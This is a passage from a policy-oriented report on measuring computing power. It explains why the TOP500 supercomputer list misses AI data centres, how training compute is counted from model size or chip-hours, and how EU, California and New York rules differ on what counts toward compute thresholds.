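In 2015, the list's editors forecast that the largest machines would become about 100 times as fast over roughly the next decade, instead of the 1,000 times that the earlier trend implied. They added that growth would slow further if chips stopped improving so quickly. In the 11 years to June 2026, the speed of the first-place machine rose 65-fold, the combined speed of the list 52-fold and the speed of the last-place machine 16-fold. Growth slowed, as the editors expected, but by more than they forecast. Missing machines may explain part of the shortfall. *China retains fastest supercomputer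 in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that most new hardware now goes to AI data centres and never appears on the list.

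## Why does the TOP500 no longer show who leads in computing?

The TOP500 includes a computer only if its owner submits a result, and it ranks entries by speed at a single task in 64-bit arithmetic. This worked well while most of the fastest computers belonged to scientific centres that wanted a high rank. The largest installations now train and run AI models, mostly at lower precision, and few of their owners submit results.

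### LineShine on other tests

The organisers also publish results for two other benchmarks, HPCG and HPL-MxP. The table shows TOP500's June 2026 results, with each machine's rank in brackets.

| Machine | HPL, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPL-MxP, petaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 (1) | 22.0 (1) | 7,923 (4) |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 (2) | 17.4 (2) | 16,700 (1) |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 (3) | 14.1 (4) | 11,400 (3) |
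| Aurora (US) | 1,012 (4) | 5.6 (6) | 11,600 (2) |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,000 (5) | no result | 7,922 (5) |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 (9) | 16.0 (3) | 2,000 (10) |
| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 135 (21) | 3.8 (8) | 3,300 (7) |

High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) also solves a large system of linear equations, but each equation contains only a few of the unknowns. Simulations of heat, air or water often lead to such systems, because each point depends directly only on its neighbours. The machine starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. Each round, it reads the coefficients from memory again and does little arithmetic with each one. HPL does much more arithmetic with each number, so its result depends very little on memory speed, as Strohmaier and colleagues acknowledge.

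LineShine's design shows how much difference this makes. According to Dongarra, each of its processors can perform 60.3 trillion operations per second, but its fastest memory supplies only about 4 trillion bytes per second. A 64-bit coefficient takes up 8 bytes. If the processor does one multiplication and one addition with each coefficient it reads, its speed is at most

2 × (4 × 10^12 / 8) = 10^12 FLOP/s,

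or 1.7% of its top speed. The estimate leaves out other data that the processor has to read, and the time it spends waiting for other processors. In the actual test, LineShine reached 0.8% of its theoretical top speed, which is 1% of its speed on HPL.

Some real calculations run about as slowly as HPCG. One LineShine project, which simulates a brain with 86 billion neurons, ran at 24.4 petaflop/s on about four-fifths of the machine, close to the HPCG result. El Capitan's HPCG speed is also about 1% of its HPL speed. The figure was only 0.4% for Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that led the list in 2017. Dongarra used TaihuLight's results to renew his call for a move away from Linpack, according to The Next Platform's *Rise of China, Real-World Benchmarks Top Supercomputing Agenda*.

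LineShine ranks first on both HPL and HPCG, but the size of its lead over other machines depends on the benchmark. It is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

HPL-MxP is closer to what AI chips do well. It allows the low-precision shortcut that the TOP500 forbids. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe how it works:

1. The machine eliminates the unknowns using low-precision numbers, typically 16 bits long, and gets an approximate solution.
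2. It puts this solution back into the equations in 64-bit arithmetic, measures the error and corrects the solution. It repeats this until the error is small enough.
3. The result has to pass the same accuracy test as in HPL.
4. The score is the number of operations that HPL's method would have needed, divided by the total running time. The corrections add to the time but earn no extra credit.

LineShine scored 7.9 exaflop/s and therefore solved the equations about 3.6 times as fast as in 64-bit arithmetic. The speedup was more than ninefold for El Capitan and 24-fold for CHIE-4, a machine SoftBank built with Nvidia's AI chips. LineShine has no separate AI chips, and its theoretical top speed at 16 bits is about 11 exaflop/s, four times its speed at 64 bits. Even at that speed, it would have scored below the three American machines.

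Whether two computers meet a parity threshold can depend on the benchmark. El Capitan is slower than LineShine on HPL but more than twice as fast on HPL-MxP. LineShine is 2.2 times as fast as JUPITER Booster on HPL, which would exceed a twofold limit, but the two are almost exactly level on HPL-MxP.

A fourth ranking, the Green500, orders systems by HPL speed divided by electrical power. Its leader, KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73 billion operations per second for each watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan and 52 billion for LineShine. But KAIROS is so small that it came only 446th in the TOP500. The Green500 is good for comparing technologies, but it doesn't measure how much computing power anyone has.

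### Machines that stay off the list

In 2012, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois decided never to submit its new machine, Blue Waters, to the TOP500. Kramer (2012), the project's deputy director, explained why in *Top problems with the TOP500*. He argued that Linpack covered only one of the many methods scientists use, and that memory and connections between processors would increasingly limit most large calculations. He also argued that rank depended mainly on how much a centre had spent, so the list should publish each machine's cost. He would have preferred to replace Linpack with a set of complete scientific programs.

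Kramer added that many government and industrial sites already stayed off the list without announcing it. Readers don't know which machines are missing, so they can't correct for them.

China's absence had a larger effect on the top of the list. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale machines (capable of at least one exaflop/s) but no longer took part. The Express Tribune (2026) describes LineShine as the country's first entry in three years. Tom's Hardware reports that China stopped submitting its fastest machines earlier, in about 2021, and names two, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, that never appeared on the list. *TOP500*, an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, attributes the absence partly to security and partly to a wish to hide designs from the United States. It also cites media reports that LineShine's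 builders needed no extra approval to submit because they had no state funding.

American machines led every list from 2022 until June 2026, when a Chinese machine took first place. If China already had exascale machines during that time, the date of the change only shows when a Chinese centre chose to submit a result, and China may have caught up earlier. The most powerful Chinese machine may still be missing from the list.

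Counting each country's entries doesn't solve this problem. China had 30 machines on the June 2026 list, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). In November it still held first place but had only 18 machines, while the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking*. Machines leave the list when newer ones overtake them, so a country that rarely submits new machines will gradually disappear from it, even if it keeps building them.

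AI companies are mostly absent too. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* pointed out that the June 2025 list had no results for the supercomputers used by xAI and OpenAI. Microsoft is an exception, as its cloud service's Eagle system, which uses H100 chips, came seventh in 2026.

xAI's Colossus, one of the machines missing from the list, could probably have taken first place. The blog post *Colossus versus El Capitan* puts its theoretical top speed at 6 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, while El Capitan, then the official leader, had about 2.7. El Capitan's HPL score at the time was 1.74 exaflop/s, so Colossus would have needed only 29% of its theoretical top speed to beat that. Every machine in the current top ten reaches more than half of its own. But nobody has published an HPL result for Colossus, and getting a good one might have taken xAI a lot of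 work. An analyst quoted by The Express Tribune thinks LineShine would not make the top five if the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, entered their machines.

### How the ranking affects what people build

A voluntary ranking can also distort the design of the machines that do enter. Kramer claimed that some centres had bought too little memory and storage to afford more processors and climb the list, which left them with machines that scored well but suited fewer kinds of research. He didn't name those centres, and he was defending his own centre's decision. For the same money, he said, Blue Waters could have had three or four times its theoretical top speed if it had used only graphics processors, with very little memory and extremely small storage. He thought this would almost certainly have put it at the top of the list for some time, but that many scientists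 would have struggled to program it.

The TOP500's ban on machines built specifically for Linpack doesn't prevent a centre from choosing a somewhat less balanced machine to gain a few places. Kramer also complained that some machines appeared on the list while still being assembled at the factory, months before any scientist could use them. The 2015 entry rules addressed that complaint.

The deadlines put pressure on engineers as well. In ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, Scott Atchley, chief technology officer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that Frontier was running at only about half the expected speed shortly before the deadline for the June 2022 list. Oak Ridge and the manufacturers held daily calls to find the cause. Changing one line of software then almost doubled the speed, and a run that finished at about six in the morning passed one exaflop/s. Finding the fault presumably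 helped Frontier's users too. But a regulator could easily mistake such a change for an expansion, since a machine's measured speed can almost double overnight with no new hardware.

The Green500 gives owners a different reason to be selective. Among machines with the same technology, smaller ones tend to be slightly more efficient, so an owner may rank higher by submitting only part of a large installation. Several of the top ten in June 2026 had names that suggest they were parts of larger systems, such as "Levante GPU extension", "Otus (GPU only)" and "SSC-24 Energy Module". A centre may buy or operate such parts separately, though, so the names don't prove that anyone was trying to improve a rank.

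Chip makers now focus less on the 64-bit speed that HPL measures. Dongarra and Luszczek note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are slower on 64-bit numbers than the Hopper chips they replaced. Tom's Hardware argues that Western laboratories are now optimising for mixed-precision AI work instead of 64-bit rankings. A country could therefore fall in the TOP500 because its centres bought chips that are better for AI.

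### Why so few machines were new in November 2026

The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, the fewest ever recorded, compared with an average of about 190 until 2012. The number had already fallen to 45 by November 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by just 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. The largest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in 12th place with 0.34 exaflop/s, equal to about two-fifths of the increase.

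The TOP500's organisers say that technology has not slowed down. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, their explanation is that hyperscalers are buying so much hardware that memory and other components have become hard to get. They cite an estimate that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and conclude that growth has moved to "AI factories", very large clusters of AI chips.

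A shortage of components would explain why scientific centres are installing fewer new machines, but not why AI clusters are missing from the list. Some of those clusters are big enough to qualify many times over, but their owners don't submit results. If the shortage ended tomorrow, the list would gain more scientific machines but would still leave out most AI hardware.

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the combined speed of the TOP500 rose by 31%, or by 16% without LineShine. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by 150% a year. The TOP500 total covers all the machines on the list, while Epoch AI's estimate covers only new sales. Even so, anyone who used the TOP500 to judge how fast the world's computing capacity was growing would get a result that was far too low.

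### Ranking AI data centres instead

Epoch AI tries to fill this gap by tracking the largest known AI data centres, without relying on their owners to run a benchmark and submit the result. In November 2026 it was tracking 96 sites with a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had about 2.1 million, or 13% of the total.

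Tom's Hardware cites Epoch AI for a very similar figure, more than 15 million, but describes it as the capacity of the whole world. If both figures were current, these 96 sites could hold almost all the world's AI chips. More likely, the world figure is older, or one of the two articles describes its figure wrongly.

LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, would be a small AI data centre. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so LineShine's 11 exaflop/s equals about 11,000 H100s. On 8-bit numbers, an H100 is about twice as fast and LineShine almost four times as fast, so LineShine equals about 20,000 H100s. The average site that Epoch AI tracks has the equivalent of 165,000 H100s, or 8 to 15 times as many.

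The conversion doesn't work in the other direction. A number of H100-equivalents can't tell us how fast a data centre would run HPL, mainly because chips differ so much in how they handle 64-bit numbers. Lux, a new American machine for AI and scientific work, can reach 20 exaflop/s on 8-bit numbers but only 0.317 on 64-bit ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. That is a ratio of 63 to 1. For LineShine, the ratio is about 15 to 1. If we used Lux's ratio to estimate LineShine's 64-bit speed from its 8-bit speed, we would get

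40.2 / 63 = 0.64 exaflop/s,

less than a quarter of the correct figure of 2.7.

The conversion also changes between chip generations. CHIE-4 uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and another Japanese machine, ABCI 3.0, uses the older Hopper chips. CHIE-4 is 7% slower than ABCI 3.0 on HPL but about 40% faster on HPL-MxP. An AI company that replaced ABCI 3.0 with CHIE-4 would gain H100-equivalents but lose HPL speed.

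Even if every chip had the same ratio, we would know only the theoretical top speed, and an HPL score also depends on the network between the chips. Among the five exascale machines, HPL speed ranges from 51% of the theoretical top speed for Aurora to 82% for JUPITER Booster. A total in H100-equivalents adds up the chips, whether or not they can work together on one training run.

A ranking of sites also differs from a ranking of developers. SpaceX has one of the two largest known sites, yet its AI company was fifth in compute stock at the end of 2025. A developer with many medium-sized sites can have more capacity than one with a single huge site. To apply a parity threshold, a regulator would have to find out who uses the chips in each building.

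### What the list was meant to measure

Defenders of the TOP500 reply that it was not designed to measure all computing. Strohmaier and colleagues, who edit the list, wrote in 2015 that they chose one benchmark to get reproducible, comparable results, and never claimed that it represented most scientific work. They also said the list was not meant to guide purchases. Dongarra had acknowledged the weakness by 2002, when he told HPCwire that the benchmark was "just one application and one number".

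A machine with a high HPL score can also be fast at real scientific work. Atchley told ITPro that scientific calculations on Frontier have exceeded an exaflop/s, close to its HPL score. Two engine makers, GE and Safran, used the machine to study turbulence around a new type of jet engine that is too large for any wind tunnel. An HPL score is therefore close to the upper limit for useful work, which can run nearly that fast or, like the brain simulation on LineShine, at about a hundredth of that speed.

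The editors went further, arguing that a more balanced benchmark might change the rank of individual machines but would probably not alter the long-term picture much. Recent leaders give some reason to doubt this. Fugaku led the list until 2022, and El Capitan led it from November 2024. In their latest results, El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL, 8.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, and only 9% faster on HPCG. Fugaku is unusually good at HPCG, so this pair exaggerates the difference, and two machines are too few to establish a trend. But someone comparing them could report rapid progress or almost none, depending on the benchmark.

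The editors' defence also concerns the choice of test, but a better test would not add the missing machines to the list. In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues could reasonably treat the list as a picture of large-scale computing, when scientific centres still owned most of the largest machines. In 2026, it ranks the scientific computers whose owners want them listed, along with a few commercial ones. It can show that LineShine is faster than El Capitan at solving dense systems of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, but not whether China or the United States has more computing power for AI.

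## How is the compute of a training run counted?

A parity threshold written in FLOP needs a count of the operations in each training run. One formula gives this number for HPL because everyone who runs it solves the same kind of problem by the same method, but training runs differ in their models, data and chips. A developer can work out the count from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. There was no standard method when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. The European Commission and lawmakers in California and New York have since set out what a developer should include in the count, but their rules differ.

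### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, it predicts the next token over and over while the computer adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the number of operations for each parameter and each token:

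1. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. This is the forward pass, and it takes two operations.
2. To learn from the error, the computer works out how much a small change in the parameter would have changed it. This takes another multiplication and another addition.
3. The computer also works out how much a change in the incoming number would have changed the error, because it needs this to correct the parameters in earlier layers of the model. This takes two more operations.

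The last two steps make up the backward pass. Changing the parameter adds very little computation, because the computer does it only once for each large batch of tokens.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, similarly multiplies the compute of the forward pass by three. It leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text, because attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models the paper covered. Attention takes more compute when the model reads more text at once, so the formula undercounts more for models trained on long documents.

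The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore recommend the formula only for "large" models. But they define a model as large if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. Even for a model that reads a million tokens at once, a twelfth is only about 83,000, so every current language model counts as large. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites uses a much stricter test, which compares a twelfth of the number of tokens with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of its parameter count.

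### Parameters that sit out

The formula also assumes that every token passes through every parameter. Google's T5 was an early exception. It has one half for reading text and another for writing it, so each token passes through only half of the parameters, and the factor is 3 instead of 6. The smallest T5 had 60 million parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. They contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the ones that handle a given token. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

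6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

For example, *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the formula to count the training compute of two models from the data company DatologyAI. The larger model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

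### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in useful operations. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A developer can calculate utilisation from how fast the model gets through its data. Meta trained its 2023 model LLaMA 65B on 2,048 A100 chips, and each chip processed about 380 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter and token, its speed was

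6 × (65 × 10^9) × 380 = 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The A100's peak is 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so utilisation was about 47%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports 49%, probably because its calculation includes attention.

The same chips may have performed more operations than this suggests. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token, raising the total from six to eight, which is why a formula for training time from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, uses 8 instead of 6. A developer who counted the recalculation would therefore report up to a third more compute than one who left it out.

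Utilisation also depends on what counts as the peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports that its H100 chips averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s. This is 56% of Nvidia's official peak of 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook lists as achievable. Either percentage gives the right count when multiplied by its own peak, but multiplying the official peak by 70% would make the count about 24% too high.

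### Two published runs, counted both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are good test cases because their developers published enough information to apply both methods. Both runs date from 2024, and developers of leading models have published such complete figures less often since.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
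| Count from the model | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Chips at full 16-bit speed | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Count from the chips at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation that would make the counts agree | 35% | 33% |

For Llama, the count from the chips is 16% higher than the count from the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100s, with utilisation of 38–43% while training was running normally. The total of 30.84 million chip-hours may also include some later training and time when the run had stopped or was restarting, which would make the count from the chips too high. The count from the model is slightly low because it leaves out attention.

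DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. The 2.788 million hours cover the whole of training. Pre-training alone took 2.664 million hours, and using that figure would raise the implied utilisation from 33% to 35%.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The chips are twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was about 17%, half the 16-bit figure. Neither figure is exact, because the run used both formats. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would estimate 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times the count from the model.

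Using both methods can expose large mistakes. For example, counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would imply utilisation of 600% of the 16-bit peak, which is impossible. The published chip-hours can also be checked against the number of chips. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for 55 days, or 2.70 million chip-hours, which is within about 3% of the published total.

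Such checks help find even simple errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for evaluating AI research assistants, includes a test case claiming that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours to train. The comma should be a decimal point, so the figure is a thousand times too large. With that many hours, DeepSeek-V3 would have used over six times as much compute as Grok 4.

### When the methods disagree twelvefold

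The two methods can differ far more for small models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission supports this threshold with estimates for eight unnamed models with about a billion parameters. The highest is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for "Model H", which the Commission calculated from 370,000 H100-hours of training by assuming 50% utilisation.

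Model H is very probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta published the same number of hours on the same chips. *ÜberWeb* estimates that model's compute from its billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, and gets 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a twelfth of the Commission's estimate, and it is below the threshold while the Commission's is above. With this figure, Model H would have had the lowest compute of the eight models instead of the highest.

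The methods would agree only if utilisation were about 4%. But Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B partly to imitate the predictions of two larger models, and the count based on the small model's size leaves out the chip time used to run them. Whether that time belongs in the total depends on the rule. Below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which could be read as including or excluding the larger models' predictions.

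### Chips at full speed

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests an even simpler hardware method in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute: multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The brief doesn't mention utilisation, so taken literally, the method gives the most computation the chips could have done. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York and about three times the model's real training compute.

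The Forum presents this as a first check and considers the count from the model more precise. It works well for that purpose, because a developer whose upper limit is below the threshold needs no better estimate. But the developer has to use the right peak speed. For DeepSeek-V3, the upper limit is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the 8-bit peak, which is above it.

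### What the rules include

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words (New York State Senate, amended text, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The table compares these laws with the Forum's brief and the Commission's rules for the 10^25 threshold.

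| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of numbers | All operations equal | All operations equal | Integer or floating-point, no weighting given |
| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Discarded branches left out | Left out if only people learned from them | Not mentioned |
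| Fine-tuning | No explicit rule | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Not named, but parameter updates count | Counted |
| AI-generated training data | Not mentioned | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training of a teacher model | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training of a reward model | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Accuracy | Approximations may change the total by less than 5% | Within 30% of the reported estimate | Not stated |

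Under the Commission's rules, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect it to exceed 10^25 FLOP. They report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they made it. If they expect to stay below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring the total, because later training of the same model adds to it. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

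### Precision and recomputation

The Forum counts all operations equally because it considers their total number the main driver of capability. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore do up to twice as much counted compute with the same chips in the same time. But under the American chip export controls, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so the switch could double a developer's counted training compute without changing how much processing power it holds under those rules.

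The Forum and the Commission both leave out recomputation because it saves memory without improving the model. If a rule included it, a developer with less memory could report a larger run than a competitor that trained an identical model. The state laws do not mention recomputation, but a strict reading might include it because the chips do perform the extra operations. For a run with 8 × 10^25 useful operations, recomputing the entire forward pass would raise the total to about 1.07 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

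### Discarded work

The Forum does not count abandoned versions of a model, because the final model contains nothing from them. The Commission similarly excludes failed experiments in generating data and exploratory research that contributes only "through lessons learnt by humans". But those lessons may be a large part of what makes a developer good, and Denain and Wu estimate that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs.

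If a developer generates 100 samples with an AI model and trains only on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Generating text requires only a forward pass, so it uses two operations per parameter per token, instead of the six used in training. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and is trained on them, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. Counting only the training would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the 260 units.

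The Commission exempts public data because it may be impossible to tell generated text on the internet from other text. But the exemption lets a developer lower its official count by publishing its generated data, even if it trains on the same data. Any competitor that downloaded the data could also use it with a smaller official count.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries to solve problems and learns from a score for each attempt. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the count. They argued that the known links between compute and performance concern pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model too often for repeated measurement to be practical, and that post-training uses little compute. Fine-tuning usually took about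 1% of pre-training compute, and the largest share Heim and Koessler had found for a general-purpose model was about 14%.

The last argument has weakened since 2024. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason through problems. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Growth at that rate can't last long, because reinforcement learning would soon use most of a developer's training chips. But at that rate, reinforcement learning compute would grow from a fifth of pre-training compute to more than pre-training compute in less than five months.

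The state laws explicitly include reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidance on counting doesn't mention it but covers all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The attempts the model generates during this training closely resemble private AI-generated data, so the compute used to generate them probably counts too, even for attempts the model doesn't learn from.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate from chip-hours. When a model generates text, its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, as in the HPCG benchmark, so utilisation can be far lower than in pre-training. Assuming 40% utilisation for all of a developer's chip-hours could therefore overestimate the compute of a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

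The state laws count the compute used for the original training run and any later changes, even if another developer trained the original model. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore have a frontier model. But the company would apparently not become a frontier developer, which the laws define as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on such a model. A parity threshold would also need to separate a developer's own compute from the model's total, or a small company could appear level with the leader after briefly fine-tuning a downloaded model.

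### Teacher models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". This involves compute for training the teacher, running it to produce its predictions, and training the student. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the laws in California and New York don't mention it, although the teacher can pass on much of its ability to the student.

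An earlier version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a separate rule for models distilled from a frontier model. It covered them if the compute for the student model's final training run cost more than $5 million at average American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, a common assumption for DeepSeek-V3, $5 million would buy 2.5 million chip-hours. With DeepSeek's efficiency, this is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 3% of the main threshold. Because the limit was set in dollars, its equivalent in FLOP would have risen as computing became cheaper. The amended law dropped the provision.

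If a regulator added the teacher's compute to every student's total, it would count a 10^26 FLOP teacher with ten students ten times and treat even the smallest student as a frontier model. A parity threshold based on each developer's largest run already counts the teacher as a separate run, if the rule covers unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that Meta distilled smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A rule that covered only the smaller models would have missed the largest run behind them. Students whose teacher belongs to another company are harder to account for, because the student's developer benefits from a large run without having done one.

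### One run, several totals

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that a model with 80 billion active parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then spends a fifth as much on reinforcement learning, the share for R1-Zero. It also spends a quarter as much on generating private training data, the share that Epoch AI gives for Microsoft's phi-4. (Epoch AI considers phi-4 a fairly extreme case.)

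| What the developer counts | Total, FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommended | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Also reinforcement learning, as in California and New York | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Also private AI-generated data, as the Commission requires | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also recomputation during pre-training, which the Commission excludes | 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes |

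Epoch AI also uses the method in the second row. It adds pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out compute used to generate data, so its estimates can't be compared directly with totals reported under the Commission's rules.

The developer in the example has to notify the Commission only because of the generated data. Even then, the 30% margin could delay the notification. If the developer honestly estimated 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP before training, the estimate would be below the threshold but accurate enough, because the true total of 1.04 × 10^25 is within 30% of it. The developer would then have to notify the Commission once its monitoring revealed that the total was above the threshold.

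Heim and Koessler considered the exact counting method unimportant because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. This is a good argument for a fixed threshold. At fivefold annual growth, a 30% difference in the count changes when the largest runs cross the threshold by about two months. The argument is weaker for a limit on the gap between developers, since counting rules can change one developer's total more than another's.

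In the earlier example, developers A and B used 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that was pre-training, A's run is 2.5 times the size of B's, which is within a threefold limit. If each developer also uses a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning, the totals become 6 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26, and the ratio stays at 2.5. But A might also generate private training data, using a quarter as much compute as it did for pre-training, while B uses only public data. Under the Commission's rules, A's total would then rise to 7.25 × 10^26 and the ratio to 3.02, which is over the limit. Under California's definition, which doesn't mention generated data, A could argue that the ratio was still 2.5. If A published the data, the ratio would return to 2.5 under the Commission's rules too, even though neither model had changed.

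## Why can runs of equal size give unequal models?

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 is clearly the better model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into one scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year on this scale, so OpenAI made about a year's worth of progress with a smaller training run.

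OpenAI's GPT-5 took around a fifth as much training compute as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 2.65 against 2.51. A parity threshold measured in FLOP would have put xAI about five times ahead.

Even a correct count of operations therefore isn't enough to show how far apart two developers are. The gap also depends on their training methods, the quality of their data, how much they borrow from existing models, and how much compute their models use for each answer.

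### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to express these differences in FLOP. Researchers choose an older method as a reference and ask how much compute it would have needed to get the same result:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If a new method needs a third of the compute the old one did, the efficiency gain is 3. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

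Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement of this kind, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published image recognition models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The size of the fall depends on the target, because early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute but might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Better methods therefore seem to matter less when the target is easy, and seem to explain almost everything when it is hard. Two developers' methods could likewise appear close or far apart, depending on the performance level at which a regulator compared them.

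### How fast do methods improve?

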